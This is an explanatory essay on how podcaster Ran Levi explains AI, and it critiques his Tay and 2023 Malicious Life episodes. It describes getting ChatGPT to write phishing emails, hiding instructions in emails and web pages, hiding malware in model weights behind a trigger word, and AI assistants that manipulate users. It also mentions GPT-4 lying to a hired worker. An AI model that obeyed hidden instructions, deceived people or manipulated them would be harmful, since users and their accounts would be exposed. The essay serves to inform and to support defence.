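# How Ran Levi explains artificial intelligence to general audiences in Hebrew and English podcasts

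## Levi's podcasts before ChatGPT and his way of telling a technical story

Ran Levi (born 1975) is an Israeli engineer, author and podcaster who explains science and technology to people with no training in either. He began his Hebrew podcast, Making History (Osim Historia), in 2007. In English he has hosted Curious Minds, on science, technology and history, and Malicious Life, on the history of cybersecurity. Both English shows discussed artificial intelligence before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and drew wide public attention to the subject. By then Levi had been explaining technical subjects to general audiences for fifteen years and had firm views on how to do it.

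### From engineering to podcasting

In It's All Journalism's *Ran Levi breaks down big ideas for Curious Minds*, Levi told Michael O'Connell that his curiosity goes back to an encyclopedia he found at home when he was ten. He captained a ship in the Israeli Navy, studied electrical engineering at the Technion, Israel's institute of technology, and then worked as an electronics engineer and programmer for several high-tech companies. In his mid-twenties he decided to write a history of perpetual motion machines, devices whose inventors promised they would run forever without fuel. The book, *Perpetuum Mobile*, sold badly. He still wanted to teach people, and when he heard about podcasts in 2006, they seemed more promising than books.

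He has written two other books, also in Hebrew. *The Little University of Science* covers the important parts of science in short chapters, according to his biography on Malicious Life's website. *Battle of Minds* is a history of computer viruses and other malicious software.

The podcast turned into a business in 2013, when Levi and Dani Timor, an IT executive and fan of the show, founded Podcast Israel. According to the Curious Minds website, they launched that show for English speakers two years later, with the Californian writer Kelly O'Laughlin as Levi's co-host. Miklosz (2016), in *Israel's biggest name in podcasting*, calls Curious Minds an adaptation of Making History, and the team included a translator, Dina Bar-Menahem, who also edited the texts.

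Malicious Life started in 2017, and its Apple Podcasts page lists 265 episodes up to 2024. Levi worked on it from PI Media, the podcast production company he co-founded. Cybereason, a security company that sells protection from hackers, sponsors and produces the show, according to the show's page on the company's website. This doesn't make its stories about hackers wrong, but it is useful to know when they turn to the dangers of AI.

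### Story first, subject second

Levi thinks fear keeps people away from hard subjects more than difficulty does. He told It's All Journalism that people don't need to know economics to understand its deeper ideas, or be scientists to understand how the genome works. He said curiosity is enough, as long as big names and big ideas don't scare them off. His example was an episode of Making History on quantum mechanics and the philosophy of mathematics, subjects he thought mainstream media would rarely cover because the names alone frighten people.

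This is an optimistic view, and it depends on leaving things out. An episode lasts about 45 minutes, so he decides in advance which parts of a topic to explain and which to ignore, and he accepts that some of the ignored parts will be important. He therefore promises only that a listener can understand the main idea of a field in under an hour, not the whole field.

Levi's most detailed account of how he builds an episode comes from an interview with the podcaster Perry Carpenter, in 8th Layer Insights' *Creativity for Non-Creatives* (2022). He says most podcasters pick a topic and make an episode about it, whereas he first looks for a good story, such as that of a particular hacker. He checks only afterwards whether the story also gives him something to convey, such as a technology he could explain or an idea the listener could take home. He sometimes abandons an episode he has started because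 the story isn't good enough.

Levi likes to start telling a story before he says what the episode is about, so that listeners already care when he introduces the intimidating term. Someone who would skip an episode on cryptography may well stay for one about a spy who has lost a codebook, and by then they need the cryptography to follow the plot.

From there he regards the work as "mostly a matter of technique", and notes that people have been writing good stories since ancient Greece. He recommends *Story*, by the screenwriting teacher Robert McKee, which he has read several times, and he has also studied Stephen King. His default is the three-act structure familiar from films, in which the first act sets up a problem, the second makes it worse and the third resolves it. He attributes his taste for simple structures to being an engineer. Now and then he breaks the pattern for the challenge,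 for example by starting at the end and working backwards.

He also learned from other people's podcasts. He used to play nearly every episode of *Radiolab*, an American science show, twice, once for pleasure and once to study why the makers had put particular facts where they did. He found that they often held back something important at the start to reveal it near the end. He learned how much a voice can do alone from Dan Carlin's *Hardcore History*, which runs very long and uses no music or sound effects.

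Levi thus leaves facts out for two reasons. He withholds some for suspense and reveals them later, but he drops others entirely to keep the story simple, and listeners have no way of knowing that those are missing.

Levi can't invent a better villain, as a Hollywood writer can. He has to work with what happened, so he shapes a story by choosing and ordering the facts. He told 8th Layer Insights that this constraint has made him a better writer. It has also made him slower, and an episode of Malicious Life takes at least 50 hours, while some miniseries have taken more than 100 or even 200, most of them spent on research. He does this research partly to protect himself, because many listeners work in security and will catch a silly mistake, and most of the people in the stories are still alive and able to complain. That check works well for a thirty-year history of hacking, but less well for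 a subject that is also new to the audience, as AI was for many of them.

Levi returned to the subject in a talk to listeners in New York, which Malicious Life (2024) released that April as a 47-minute episode, *The Source Code of Malicious Life*. He explained how the show began and how he and Nate Nelson, its senior producer, craft its stories. He hoped the advice would help anyone who has to present a technically complex idea. He said the techniques are universal and that blockbuster films use them too.

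In the credits to Malicious Life's fifth-anniversary episode, on the show's website, Nelson describes his job as writing and producing the programme. The voice and general approach are Levi's, but nobody can safely credit a particular joke or comparison in a script to Levi alone.

### The method in a script of his own

Some of the older Curious Minds scripts carry the line "Written By: Ran Levi", though a translator may have helped with the English. One is the two-part *Are Software Bugs Inevitable?*, whose second part came out in February 2017. It shows how Levi explains an abstract technical problem when he is the only credited writer, although it isn't about AI.

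Levi doesn't follow his own rule about hiding the subject. He opens the Curious Minds script by saying that nobody would accept a car that broke down every few weeks, yet people put up with computers that crash. He then tells listeners that the question in the title is the main question of the episode. Next, he reminds them that a computer has a memory that holds numbers and a processor that reads a number, does some arithmetic on it and writes back the result. He asks them to think of the information in memory as food ingredients.

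The rest is mostly stories. The longest is about Virtual Case File, a program that the FBI ordered as part of a 400-million-dollar renewal of its computers. The FBI used the "waterfall" method, in which the customer specifies everything before anyone writes code, and its managers produced an 800-page document that specified details as small as the label on a single button. The agents' needs kept changing, so the document went out of date. Another 200 million dollars from Congress didn't help, and the FBI gave up on the program in January 2005.

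Before telling any of this, Levi compares the waterfall method to the work of a carpenter, who finds out what the customer wants, draws it, measures twice and cuts once. The comparison explains the method and also makes it sound sensible, so the listener is inclined to agree with the FBI just before the FBI turns out to be wrong, and wants to know why.

The explanation comes partly from a guest, Aviran Mordo, head of engineering at the web company Wix, who had worked on a large government software project with a hundred people. He left it for a team of five that started six months later and within half a year was a year ahead of the larger project's schedule. But he says the more flexible "agile" method is better suited to improving familiar products than to creating revolutionary ones like the iPhone. The rest of the explanation comes from a book and an article by the computer scientist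 Frederick Brooks, who argued that software is complex by nature because every piece of it is different. Levi illustrates this with a clockmaker in a world where every clock has a unique mechanism.

In another script, *The History of Open Source & Free Software*, Levi has Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, and Tim O'Reilly, an open-source pioneer, tell the story themselves.

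### AlphaGo and the question of intuition

AI is harder to explain with this method than the FBI's computers are, because it is mostly arithmetic. A *neural network* is a computer program made of many small units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, gives some of them more weight than others, adds them up and passes the result on. The program sets the weights itself during training. It makes a guess, measures how far off it was and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next guess is closer. The design is inspired by the brain, and *Will Learning Machines Take Over the World?* (2024), an article for young readers, introduces it that way. *Deep learning* means using networks with many layers.

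A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can write whole answers by repeating this step. *Generative AI* is the wider name for systems that produce text, images, sound or code. Gamus (2023), in *Talking with a Machine*, gives ChatGPT, DALL-E and Midjourney as examples and says there has been near consensus since their arrival that AI will take over our lives.

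In *Deep Learning & Artificial Intelligence, Pt. I*, an episode of Curious Minds, Levi and Nelson introduce the subject through the program AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion of the board game Go. Listings give no date for the episode, but it appears above one released on 2 September 2017 in the podcast's feed, so it probably came out after that, at least a year and a half after the match.

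This opening suits a storyteller. Lepetit and Fua recall in *Alpha Go and Reinforcement Learning* that Go programs played at amateur level until 2015, and that in March 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the best players in the world by four games to one. The story has a contest, a famous loser and an upset, and a listener can follow it without knowing the rules of Go. The shock gets people to listen, and the explanation that follows is supposed to dispel it. The episode's description on Curious Minds says the result shocked many in the computer world but was "only a natural development" in the recent story of AI.

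The description also includes the question of how computers can learn "skills" and "intuition". Lay listeners know both words as things a human player has, and the inverted commas leave open whether a computer has them too. Google's *AlphaGo* explains that the program's networks played thousands of games against each other and improved by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Some of these networks learned to choose moves, which is roughly the skill. Others learned to estimate who would win from a given position, which is about as close to intuition as the program gets.

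### Tay, the chatbot that went wrong in a day

The fullest early example of AI on one of Levi's shows is *Tay*, episode 144 of Malicious Life, from 2021, about a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Levi begins in 1950 with the mathematician Alan Turing and his test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a computer and has to work out which is which. He then asks listeners to imagine the day when a thinking machine sends its first message to humanity, and the message turns out to praise Hitler. He gets to Microsoft only after this.

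The technical explanation comes after the listener has met Tay and knows that something will go wrong. Simple chatbots follow rules and can answer only the questions their makers foresaw, whereas Tay, according to the script, learned from text. The script uses the word "dough" to show why learning from text is hard, since a computer can't tell from context, as a person can, whether the word means bread or money. The solution it describes is to train a program on vast amounts of text until it gets good at predicting the next word, and then let it build an answer word by word. A chatbot trained this way on mostly Buddhist texts will sound mostly Buddhist.

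That last comparison is the best part of the explanation because it shows in one line why training data matters and also sets up the disaster. The explanation covers other steps much more briefly, with only half a sentence on turning text into numbers, which the whole process depends on.

The episode then holds back a fact, as Levi admired *Radiolab* for doing. Tay starts posting racist and misogynist messages, and at first ordinary contact with the internet seems to have corrupted it. The episode later reveals that users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan had organised an attack. They had found that Tay would repeat anything on request, and according to the script it also learned from whatever it repeated. Microsoft shut it down after a day. The lines quoted from the company's apology admit to a "critical oversight" but don't describe the mechanism, so the script explains it with more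 certainty than its evidence supports.

Telling the story of a program as the story of a teenager can also mislead listeners. Tay is "obsessed" with Hitler, learns things "the hard way" and finally goes to "eternal sleep". The script adds that the chatbot didn't really understand who Hitler was, but listeners could easily remember a corrupted mind rather than a program reproducing its input. They might also conclude that all chatbots change as people talk to them. The script says this only of "self-improving" chatbots like Tay, but it soon moves on to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, without mentioning that GPT-3 had finished training before the public used it.

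The episode uses GPT-3 to show that an AI can be prejudiced without anyone attacking it. When researchers gave it the opening "Two Muslims walked into a", it continued with violence in two thirds of cases, because it had picked up the bias from its training text. For expert opinion, the episode relies on published sources instead of interviews: the bias study, a consultant's four rules for ethical chatbots, and a survey in which 68 per cent of more than 600 technology experts doubted that most AI would focus primarily on the public good by 2030. It ends with the idea that AI is a mirror for humans, and that they have only themselves to blame if they dislike what they see.

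The Malicious Life script was also fairly cautious about what such programs could do. According to the script, GPT-3 could usually keep up a conversation for four or five questions before it produced something like "It takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to 17", and the next generation should do even better. ChatGPT came out about a year later.

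## The 2023 episode on the dangers of generative AI: how it explains, and through whom

On 22 August, nearly nine months after ChatGPT came out, Malicious Life released *Is Generative AI Dangerous?* (2023), a 38-minute episode on what such programs might do to computer security. Levi opens with two older attacks. One is the worm, which he attributes to the United States and Israel, that made centrifuges fail in an Iranian nuclear facility in 2010. The other is a Russian espionage campaign that got into 18,000 organisations through a single supplier in 2020. Both changed what security people worried about, and he says generative AI has now done the same.

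His evidence is the programme of Black Hat, an annual security conference in Las Vegas, where 16 talks that August dealt with AI or machine learning. The number of talks shows how interested researchers were, but most of the AI attacks in the episode are experiments or predictions, whereas real break-ins had happened in 2010 and 2020.

Levi tells listeners that he will start simple and work towards more futuristic examples, and the source of the danger changes with each one. First, a user persuades a chatbot to help with an attack. Then a stranger hides instructions in something the chatbot reads, then someone tampers with the model itself, and finally the assistant manipulates the person who relies on it. Levi promises "five research teams", but his six guests come from four.

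### Talking a chatbot into an attack

Gil Gekker, a security researcher, wanted to see whether AI could write every word and every line of code in a cyberattack. He tells the story as a conversation in which ChatGPT wrote a fraudulent email, he praised it and asked for a change, and it wrote a better one. When ChatGPT mishandled a larger request for code, he and his colleagues split it into small ones. They got the rest from Codex, another OpenAI program, which turned English into code.

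This is easy to follow without any knowledge of code. Gekker sounds like someone coaxing work out of a willing junior colleague, which illustrates Levi's point at this stage that plain conversation is enough.

Levi then qualifies the result, saying that a real attacker probably wouldn't do the whole job this way but might use a chatbot for one part of it, such as writing good English, or to work faster. This is one of the most careful passages in the episode, though he weakens it slightly by adding that everything took "the better part of an afternoon", when Gekker has just said that one piece took about a day.

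*OpwnAI* (Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen, 2022), the original write-up of the attack, is more modest than the episode. The three worked at Check Point, a security company that Levi doesn't mention when he introduces Gekker. They called the attack an "elementary showcase" that simple procedures could stop and gave examples of how defenders could use the same tools, but the episode leaves out both points.

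### The assistant that obeys a stranger's email

Sahar Abdelnabi, then a doctoral student at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, explains the next danger in the best part of the episode.

Levi begins with what he calls "basic, boring facts". Companies are building language models into everyday programs, which fetch emails and files for the models to read. Abdelnabi points out that nobody can be sure the fetched material is trustworthy. When Levi asks what happens if it is malicious, she gives the example of a personal assistant that can read and summarise her emails and perhaps open her documents. Someone then sends her an email containing instructions.

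Levi now gives the general rule that today's AI has no sophisticated method for telling data from instructions. He then puts himself in her place, explaining that his producer, Nate Nelson, could send him an email that makes his AI assistant do something he never asked for. Levi wouldn't have to open it, because Nelson's AI could send the message and Levi's could carry out the instructions while he is "fast asleep".

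Abdelnabi supplies the case and the authority, and Levi fills in the logic between her remarks and adds a scene with two people. The sleeping man works well as the victim because people have heard for years that they shouldn't click on strange links, but he hasn't clicked on anything or done anything wrong.

Levi doesn't explain why a model can't tell the difference, though it would have taken only a few more sentences. A language model continues text. An email assistant passes the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, and nothing reliably marks the email as something to read rather than obey. A secretary who opens a letter demanding the company's files knows that the writer isn't the boss, but the model has only the text to go on.

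He is also vague about what the researchers had tested. He says "theoretically" before the scene with the sleeping man, but *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which Abdelnabi co-wrote, makes the limits much clearer. The email assistant in the paper was a mock-up that ran on OpenAI's models, but its inbox and address book supplied prepared content and it couldn't reach any real system.

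The team tested the real Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding instructions in a web page on their own computer, opening the page and letting the chatbot read it. Levi says they used a "local instance" of Bing, but only the page was local. His mistake makes the team's strongest result sound weaker than it was. A later demonstration also supports the email example. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes this demonstration, in which ChatGPT obeyed instructions hidden in an email in a connected inbox.

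Abdelnabi had explained the same work four months earlier in an ordinary interview, CyberWire's *A dark side to LLMs* (2023). She told the host, Dave Bittner, that her team had only simulated the email assistant, and that the idea had seemed "a bit of sci-fi" when they wrote the paper. In a funnier example, the team put instructions in a fake Wikipedia page about Albert Einstein, and the chatbot that read the page began to talk like a pirate. When Bittner asked what users should do, she advised them to check both the answers and the links.

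Levi's version is shorter and has the better scene, but the interview keeps the caveats. Because Levi cuts his guest down to a few sentences at a time, he needs to put the important caveats back himself, but he mostly leaves them out.

### What "prompt injection" means, and whether it happened to Tay

Levi calls both Gekker's and Abdelnabi's attacks *prompt injection*, which he defines as "tricking an LLM to do something it isn't supposed to". He calls it *indirect* prompt injection when the instructions are hidden in material the model reads.

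Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", defines it more narrowly. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, it is an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted instructions to text from someone untrusted. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form and the site runs them. Getting round a model's built-in safety filters is *jailbreaking*. Willison says an attack isn't prompt injection if nobody has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

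By that test, Abdelnabi's email is prompt injection but Gekker's experiment isn't. Ben-Moshe and colleagues never use the term. Even "tricking" is a bit strong, because ChatGPT wrote the fraudulent email when they asked for it, with a warning that it might break the rules. Levi also attributes the later trouble to the program not understanding the request.

Levi's usage was still normal in 2023. *Compromising LLMs* (2023), the slides for a Black Hat talk by Greshake and colleagues, defines prompt injection almost exactly as he does. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024), Schulhoff admits that he long used the broad meaning before an online discussion changed his mind. Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, but that was more than six months after the episode. The distinction is still disputed. According to the security vendor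 Pillar Security, both MITRE and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software weaknesses, class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection.

The broad meaning is a problem because it extends Levi's reassurance to hidden instructions as well as jailbreaking. He says that preventing prompt injection is in the AI companies' control, that they have made lots of progress, and that ChatGPT will "only become more resilient from here". This is reasonable for jailbreaking, because a company can train its model to refuse more requests. Hidden instructions are a different problem, and Greshake and colleagues write in their slides that "there can be no mitigation".

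That verdict is sweeping, and the same slides list some partial measures, such as restricting what the model can reach. But it came from his own guest's team in the same month, and he doesn't mention it. He does say that the indirect attack is more effective. Still, a listener who remembers only that the prompt injection problem is getting better will be wrong about indirect attacks, which matter more to them. Users carry out jailbreaks themselves, but they are the victims of hidden instructions, so they have a reason to be careful about which accounts an assistant can open.

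Levi also says that Microsoft "brought prompt injection to the world" with Tay. Users did get the chatbot to say offensive things through what Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) calls its "repeat after me" capability. But Tay also learned from its users, and security specialists call that part of the attack *data poisoning*, which means tampering with the material a program learns from.

MITRE ATLAS lists the case as "Tay Poisoning". *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter from an O'Reilly book on language model security, classifies it as both prompt injection and data poisoning. Levi's label is therefore defensible, but it covers only part of what happened. The show's episode about Tay, two years earlier, had explained better how the chatbot learned.

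The comparison also makes ChatGPT look like a version of Tay that is harder to manipulate, although Tay's users changed what it said to everybody and Gekker's requests affected only the answers he got himself. Levi adds that you have to be "terribly clever" to get ChatGPT to misbehave, but Gekker had done it a few minutes earlier with compliments and small requests.

### From tampered models to manipulative assistants

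In the attacks described so far, someone "puppeted" a model, as Levi puts it, but did not change it. Briland Hitaj of the research institute SRI International and Fernando Perez-Cruz of the Swiss Data Science Center describe an attack that changes the model itself. Developers often download a free, pre-trained model and adapt it to their own purposes. In a project called MaleficNet, the two researchers and their colleagues hid malicious software in such a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

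The researchers borrowed a technique from old 3G mobile phones, and Levi leaves out most of the details. He asks listeners to picture the software cut into perhaps a million pieces, each only a 0 or a 1, and spread so thinly through the model that it works as before. The researchers tried this with 12 malicious programs, and none of 32 detection engines found them. The hidden software could also survive further training of the model, because the researchers used a code that recovers a message even after some of its bits have changed.

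This is the hardest material in the episode, which relies on one picture to explain it. Perez-Cruz then offers something "more visual", a homework chatbot for history students that releases its hidden software when somebody types "Lincoln". The chatbot is imaginary, but it comes between descriptions of things the team really did. Levi says that at the trigger word "the model knows" to extract the software and run it. But weights are only numbers in a file, and separate software has to collect the pieces of the hidden program and start it. The explanation leaves out that step, so listeners could easily imagine a model that decides to attack.

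The episode moves from results to forecasts with Ben Sawyer, a professor at the University of Central Florida, and Matthew Canham, who runs the security consultancy Beyond Layer 7. They worry about "digital twins", which Canham defines as digital proxies that act online on a person's behalf. Levi adds that ChatGPT is already a kind of digital twin. This makes the danger more immediate for listeners, but the ChatGPT most people knew in 2023 answered questions and didn't act on their behalf.

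Canham bases his argument on experiments. In one, people couldn't tell artificial faces from real ones and rated the artificial ones as more trustworthy. In others, people liked and trusted a stranger's face more when it contained a little of their own. Since a webcam can capture anyone's face, Canham extrapolates from these findings that somebody could give an assistant a face that its user is inclined to trust.

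Sawyer is open about this sort of gap. His "early take", offered before any publication, is that such systems are extremely good at manipulation, perhaps as good as the most manipulative person any of us has met. Soon afterwards, Levi says without qualification that "we are vulnerable to AI."

### Two stories about people

Levi tells two true stories to show what could follow. In 2019 a managing director at a German energy company got a call from someone who sounded like his boss, Johannes, and sent more than 240,000 dollars to a supplier in Hungary. When the caller rang again to ask for more, the director became suspicious and phoned his boss himself. Soon he had the real Johannes on one line and the impostor on another, demanding to speak to him. The attacker had used AI to copy Johannes's voice.

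It's an excellent story, and it explains voice cloning without describing the technology. It also contains a practical lesson that Levi doesn't draw, which is to call back on a number you already know. But he introduces the case as an example of "unprecedented disruptions to the global economy", and the fraud was too small to be one. It also happened three years before ChatGPT. Levi connects the two by suggesting that the same criminals might now be able to automate more of the work.

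The other story is about a Belgian man who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot about climate change. His widow told reporters about it in 2023. Levi says the man took the chatbot's words to heart, which presents the chatbot as the cause, but nobody can know that from her account. Black Hat's *Me and My Evil Digital Twin* (2023), the abstract of Sawyer and Canham's talk, mentions only that someone has reported such a case. Canham said on stage that the man was already depressed, according to SC Media's *AI ‘evil twins’ may already be manipulating human nature* (2023).

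Levi tells the story as a doomed romance, down to the chatbot's profile picture. The wording is probably Nelson's, since Nelson had published almost the same passage the month before in Dark Reading's *Another AI Pitfall*. The details don't help explain how a person comes to trust a chatbot. SC Media's report does, with an example from 1966, when people attributed feelings to ELIZA, a very simple program that only rephrased what they had typed. The Belgian man's chatbot had the same name. A show about the history of technology could have discussed this connection at length.

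The Belgian case did not involve an attacker either. Canham then describes a "nightmare scenario" in which someone seeks out vulnerable people and uses an AI companion to nudge them towards harm. Because this scenario comes straight after the account of a real death, it sounds like something that has already happened.

### Six guests and no opponent

Levi and Nelson chose guests with firsthand knowledge of their subjects. Four days before the episode, Willison (2023) wrote in a post on *Compromising LLMs* that Abdelnabi's paper was the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks he had seen. But all six guests talk mainly about their own research, and nobody from outside assesses it. Some also have a commercial interest in the danger. Canham's firm trains employees to resist manipulation, and Gekker's employer, like the show's sponsor, sells security products.

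Nobody challenges them. In the only interviewer's question in the transcript, Nelson asks Canham for the worst case. Canham says that a Google engineer lost his job because he believed a model was sentient. The abstract of Canham's own talk says the man broke a confidentiality agreement, but nobody in the episode corrects the simpler version.

The episode could easily have done better. Canham told the Black Hat audience that GPT-4 had shown "some kind of awareness" when it lied to a worker it had hired online. Paul Wagenseil, reporting for SC Media, quoted this and remarked that Canham might himself be treating a machine as human.

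Levi and Nelson could draw on a disagreement between their own guests. Sawyer had told Nelson for the Dark Reading article that language models could write fraudulent emails before ChatGPT became famous, and that this danger was "in the past". The episode, however, uses Gekker's fraudulent email as its first example of how ChatGPT will change cybersecurity.

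## Hope and danger in Levi's account, and how his 2023 judgements have held up

Levi closed the August episode by promising to look at defences next, if defence was possible. The sequel, *Can We Stop the AI Cyber Threat?*, came out on 4 September 2023, according to the episode list of Cybereason's *Malicious Life*. Five of the six guests return, and a telephone engineer called Roger Anderson joins them.

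The episode starts with a real case from February 2023, when analysts at Graphika, a company that studies social media, came across a clip from an unknown outlet called Wolf News. The presenter's lips didn't quite match her words. At first the analysts suspected a cheap production with a paid actor, but a reverse image search found the same presenters in marketing videos for a freight company and a firm that handles wills. All the videos were made with the same AI software, and the news clips were the work of a disinformation group aligned with China's government.

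Levi holds back the explanation as usual, but he gives a better sense of proportion than he did in August. He tells listeners that malicious actors had so far used generative AI mostly for disinformation. Someone who had heard only the August episode could easily have thought that hidden instructions and tampered models were already common. He then undercuts this a little by calling the problem "AI malware", since a fake newsreader isn't malware and antivirus software wouldn't detect it.

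### Remedies and their limits

Sawyer wants psychologists, therapists and negotiators to help decide how chatbots talk to people. He argues that many of the people who had publicly broken the big models' rules were good with language but weren't programmers. That's a sensible point, but he doesn't explain what a negotiator would change in a chatbot. Levi remarks that social problems require social solutions, then moves on.

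Hitaj is more concrete about malicious software hidden in a model. Developers can limit their downloads to models from sources they trust, and a company can watermark its model to prove where it came from. Levi points out that trusted companies can also distribute infected software, so Hitaj's team also tried to destroy the hidden program by setting a few of the model's weights to zero. Levi explains the reasoning well. A neural network has so many weights that it works almost as well without a few of them, whereas an ordinary program can fail if one piece is missing.

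A setback followed when the researchers hid Stuxnet, the worm from the opening of the August episode, in a model trained on images, and the worm survived. Removing whole neurons, the units that the weights connect, destroyed the worm but also damaged the model. Levi admits that it would take a lot of skill to use this method without ruining the model.

Abdelnabi is the least hopeful, and she gives the explanation missing in August, that a model reads instructions and emails through one channel. She adds that a filter can look for a programming language's fixed set of commands, but an instruction to a chatbot can be in any language and take any form. Levi usefully asks what a model should do with a sentence in an email that only reads like an instruction.

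Her team suggested two partial remedies. Developers could train models with more human oversight, where people judge the answers and the training favours the good ones, or they could add another program to filter what the model reads. Levi warns that the training would take a long time and calls the filter "very theoretical". His description of the filter is confusing, because he says it would check data without ingesting it, but a filter has to read text to check it. He probably means that the filter couldn't carry out any instructions it found.

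He is more optimistic about AI as a tool for defenders. Gekker, whom he now links to Check Point, uses Codex to write small programs, such as one that checks a suspicious file against an online database of malicious software. Analysts also ask ChatGPT to explain deliberately scrambled code, which used to take them a couple of hours to work out. These uses save time but don't address the problem of hidden instructions.

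### Anderson's bots and the war between AIs

Most of the fun in the episode comes from Anderson, who hates telemarketers. In 2014 he thought of building bots that answer their calls and pretend to be gullible people about to buy something. The early bots played recordings of his friends and family complaining about the fridge or arguing with a daughter about leggings. In one, the bot says there is a bee on it and asks the caller to keep talking while it stays quiet. A caller who spends eight to twelve minutes with a bot can't bother anyone else in that time.

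The early bots struggled to keep a conversation going for long, so in 2023 Anderson connected them to ChatGPT. Levi lets him explain how a call works. One program turns the caller's words into text, which Anderson's software sends to ChatGPT with instructions to play a character such as an old man or a secret agent. A voice-cloning service then reads out the reply. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be useful and efficient, so Anderson had to write a long prompt to make it waste people's time.

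This is the clearest account of a working AI system in either episode. It also shows that both sides can use the same technology, because the criminals who fooled the German managing director had used voice cloning too. Levi mentions both cases but doesn't connect them.

Still, Anderson's bots deal with the least worrying danger in the two episodes. They can keep a telemarketer on the line, but they don't protect anyone from an email with hidden instructions. Levi groups them with more aggressive tactics, such as a YouTuber's program that flooded malicious websites with traffic in 2018, and doesn't mention that attacking a computer can be illegal even if it belongs to a criminal. He also doesn't ask what happens when the software picks the wrong target. Anderson's bots would only annoy a caller, but a program that takes down websites could ruin an innocent business.

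Levi admits that telemarketers and hackers could deploy bots of their own. Hitaj calls this a cat-and-mouse game, and Canham thinks one AI will very likely send fraudulent emails while another replies to waste its time. Levi goes further, describing a war of attrition between good and bad AI, with humans "watching from the sidelines" or unaware of it.

At the end of the August episode, Levi calls AI a remarkable technology that could bring significant good to the world, provided people work out the safeguards beforehand. In September he is funnier but more fatalistic, and he puts most of his hope in fighting back once an attack has begun.

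Neither episode gives an example of that "significant good" outside security. Levi makes only the danger vivid. Listeners hear in detail how AI could rob or deceive them, while the main benefit they hear about is protection from criminals, some of whom use AI themselves.

### The 2023 judgements in 2026

Levi's boldest claim in September is that there is "really no debate" that defenders were using AI far better than attackers. He says this as narrator, in a script that Nelson may have written, and no guest says it. He gives no measure of the defenders' lead, and part of his evidence is spam filters and network monitors, which used AI long before ChatGPT. Because the claim is about 2023, later attacks can't disprove it, but they can show whether the lead lasted.

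By late 2026 attackers had learned to use AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used frameworks in which AI agents carry out much of a break-in. Security testers had built these frameworks to find weaknesses in their own organisations' defences. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) describes one such tool, ARTEX, which attackers began to abuse within weeks of its release in July.

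On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted governments, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. It didn't specify which agencies were targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*) or say how many incidents there were, so the scale is hard to judge.

Defenders have gained too. In a speech for 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, credited AI with helping people find and fix weaknesses faster than ever, and noted that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later, and in December it published a post titled *A major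 step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). None of this shows which side is ahead, but the claim that there is "no debate" no longer holds.

Levi's more modest forecast from August, that hackers would mostly use language models to work faster or reach more targets, has held up much better. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and to increase the scale of their work, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. The weaknesses attackers exploited in autumn 2026 weren't new, as the title of the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) suggests.

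Levi's picture of humans on the sidelines has proved only partly right. The FBI describes the attacks as "largely automated", but people still pick the targets and supervise. According to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, the FBI recommends that defenders contain attacks automatically but have a person approve payments.

Levi's claim that ChatGPT would "only become more resilient" is harder to check, because these warnings are about break-ins, not how often tricks work on a chatbot. But "only" was already doubtful in August, because a company can train its chatbot to resist every trick it knows about and still miss the next one. In the same episode of Malicious Life, Sawyer describes a trick that researchers had found just before the episode, the malicious suffix, which is text that a user adds to a forbidden request so that the model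 carries on as if it had already agreed to answer.

The claim also matters less than Levi suggests. The NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs partly to cheap, capable open models, which people can run on their own computers, outside the developer's control. An attacker with such a model doesn't need to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. Levi had some indication of this in September, when he described WormGPT, a chatbot that someone was selling to criminals as a ChatGPT without ethical limits.

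Abdelnabi's view that hidden instructions have no ready solution rests on a better argument, because it follows from how language models read text. Training can teach a model to ignore more of these instructions, but it doesn't give the model a separate channel for the instructions it should obey. The 2026 attacks don't settle the matter, since the attackers ran the AI agents themselves, so they didn't need to hijack a victim's assistant. Levi was more careful about this in September than in August, and left open whether anything will solve the problem.

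The forecast that trusted assistants could manipulate people came mainly from Sawyer and Canham, though Levi endorsed it. Sawyer feared that someone could cheaply run thousands of manipulative assistants and place them in many parts of a person's life. Canham added that intelligence does not protect people, because clever people find better excuses for their biases.

Some evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. A reporter for 404 Media's *Meta's AI Chatbots Are a Disaster* found chatbots essentially posing as licensed therapists. LSE, a London university, describes a podcast series with firsthand accounts from people who developed delusions rooted in AI. The series' presenter had been through an "AI spiral" himself, although he didn't find it entirely negative. These cases suggest that people can trust a chatbot far too much, but they don't show how often that happens or that chatbots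 are as manipulative as Sawyer thought.

### Danger without an attacker

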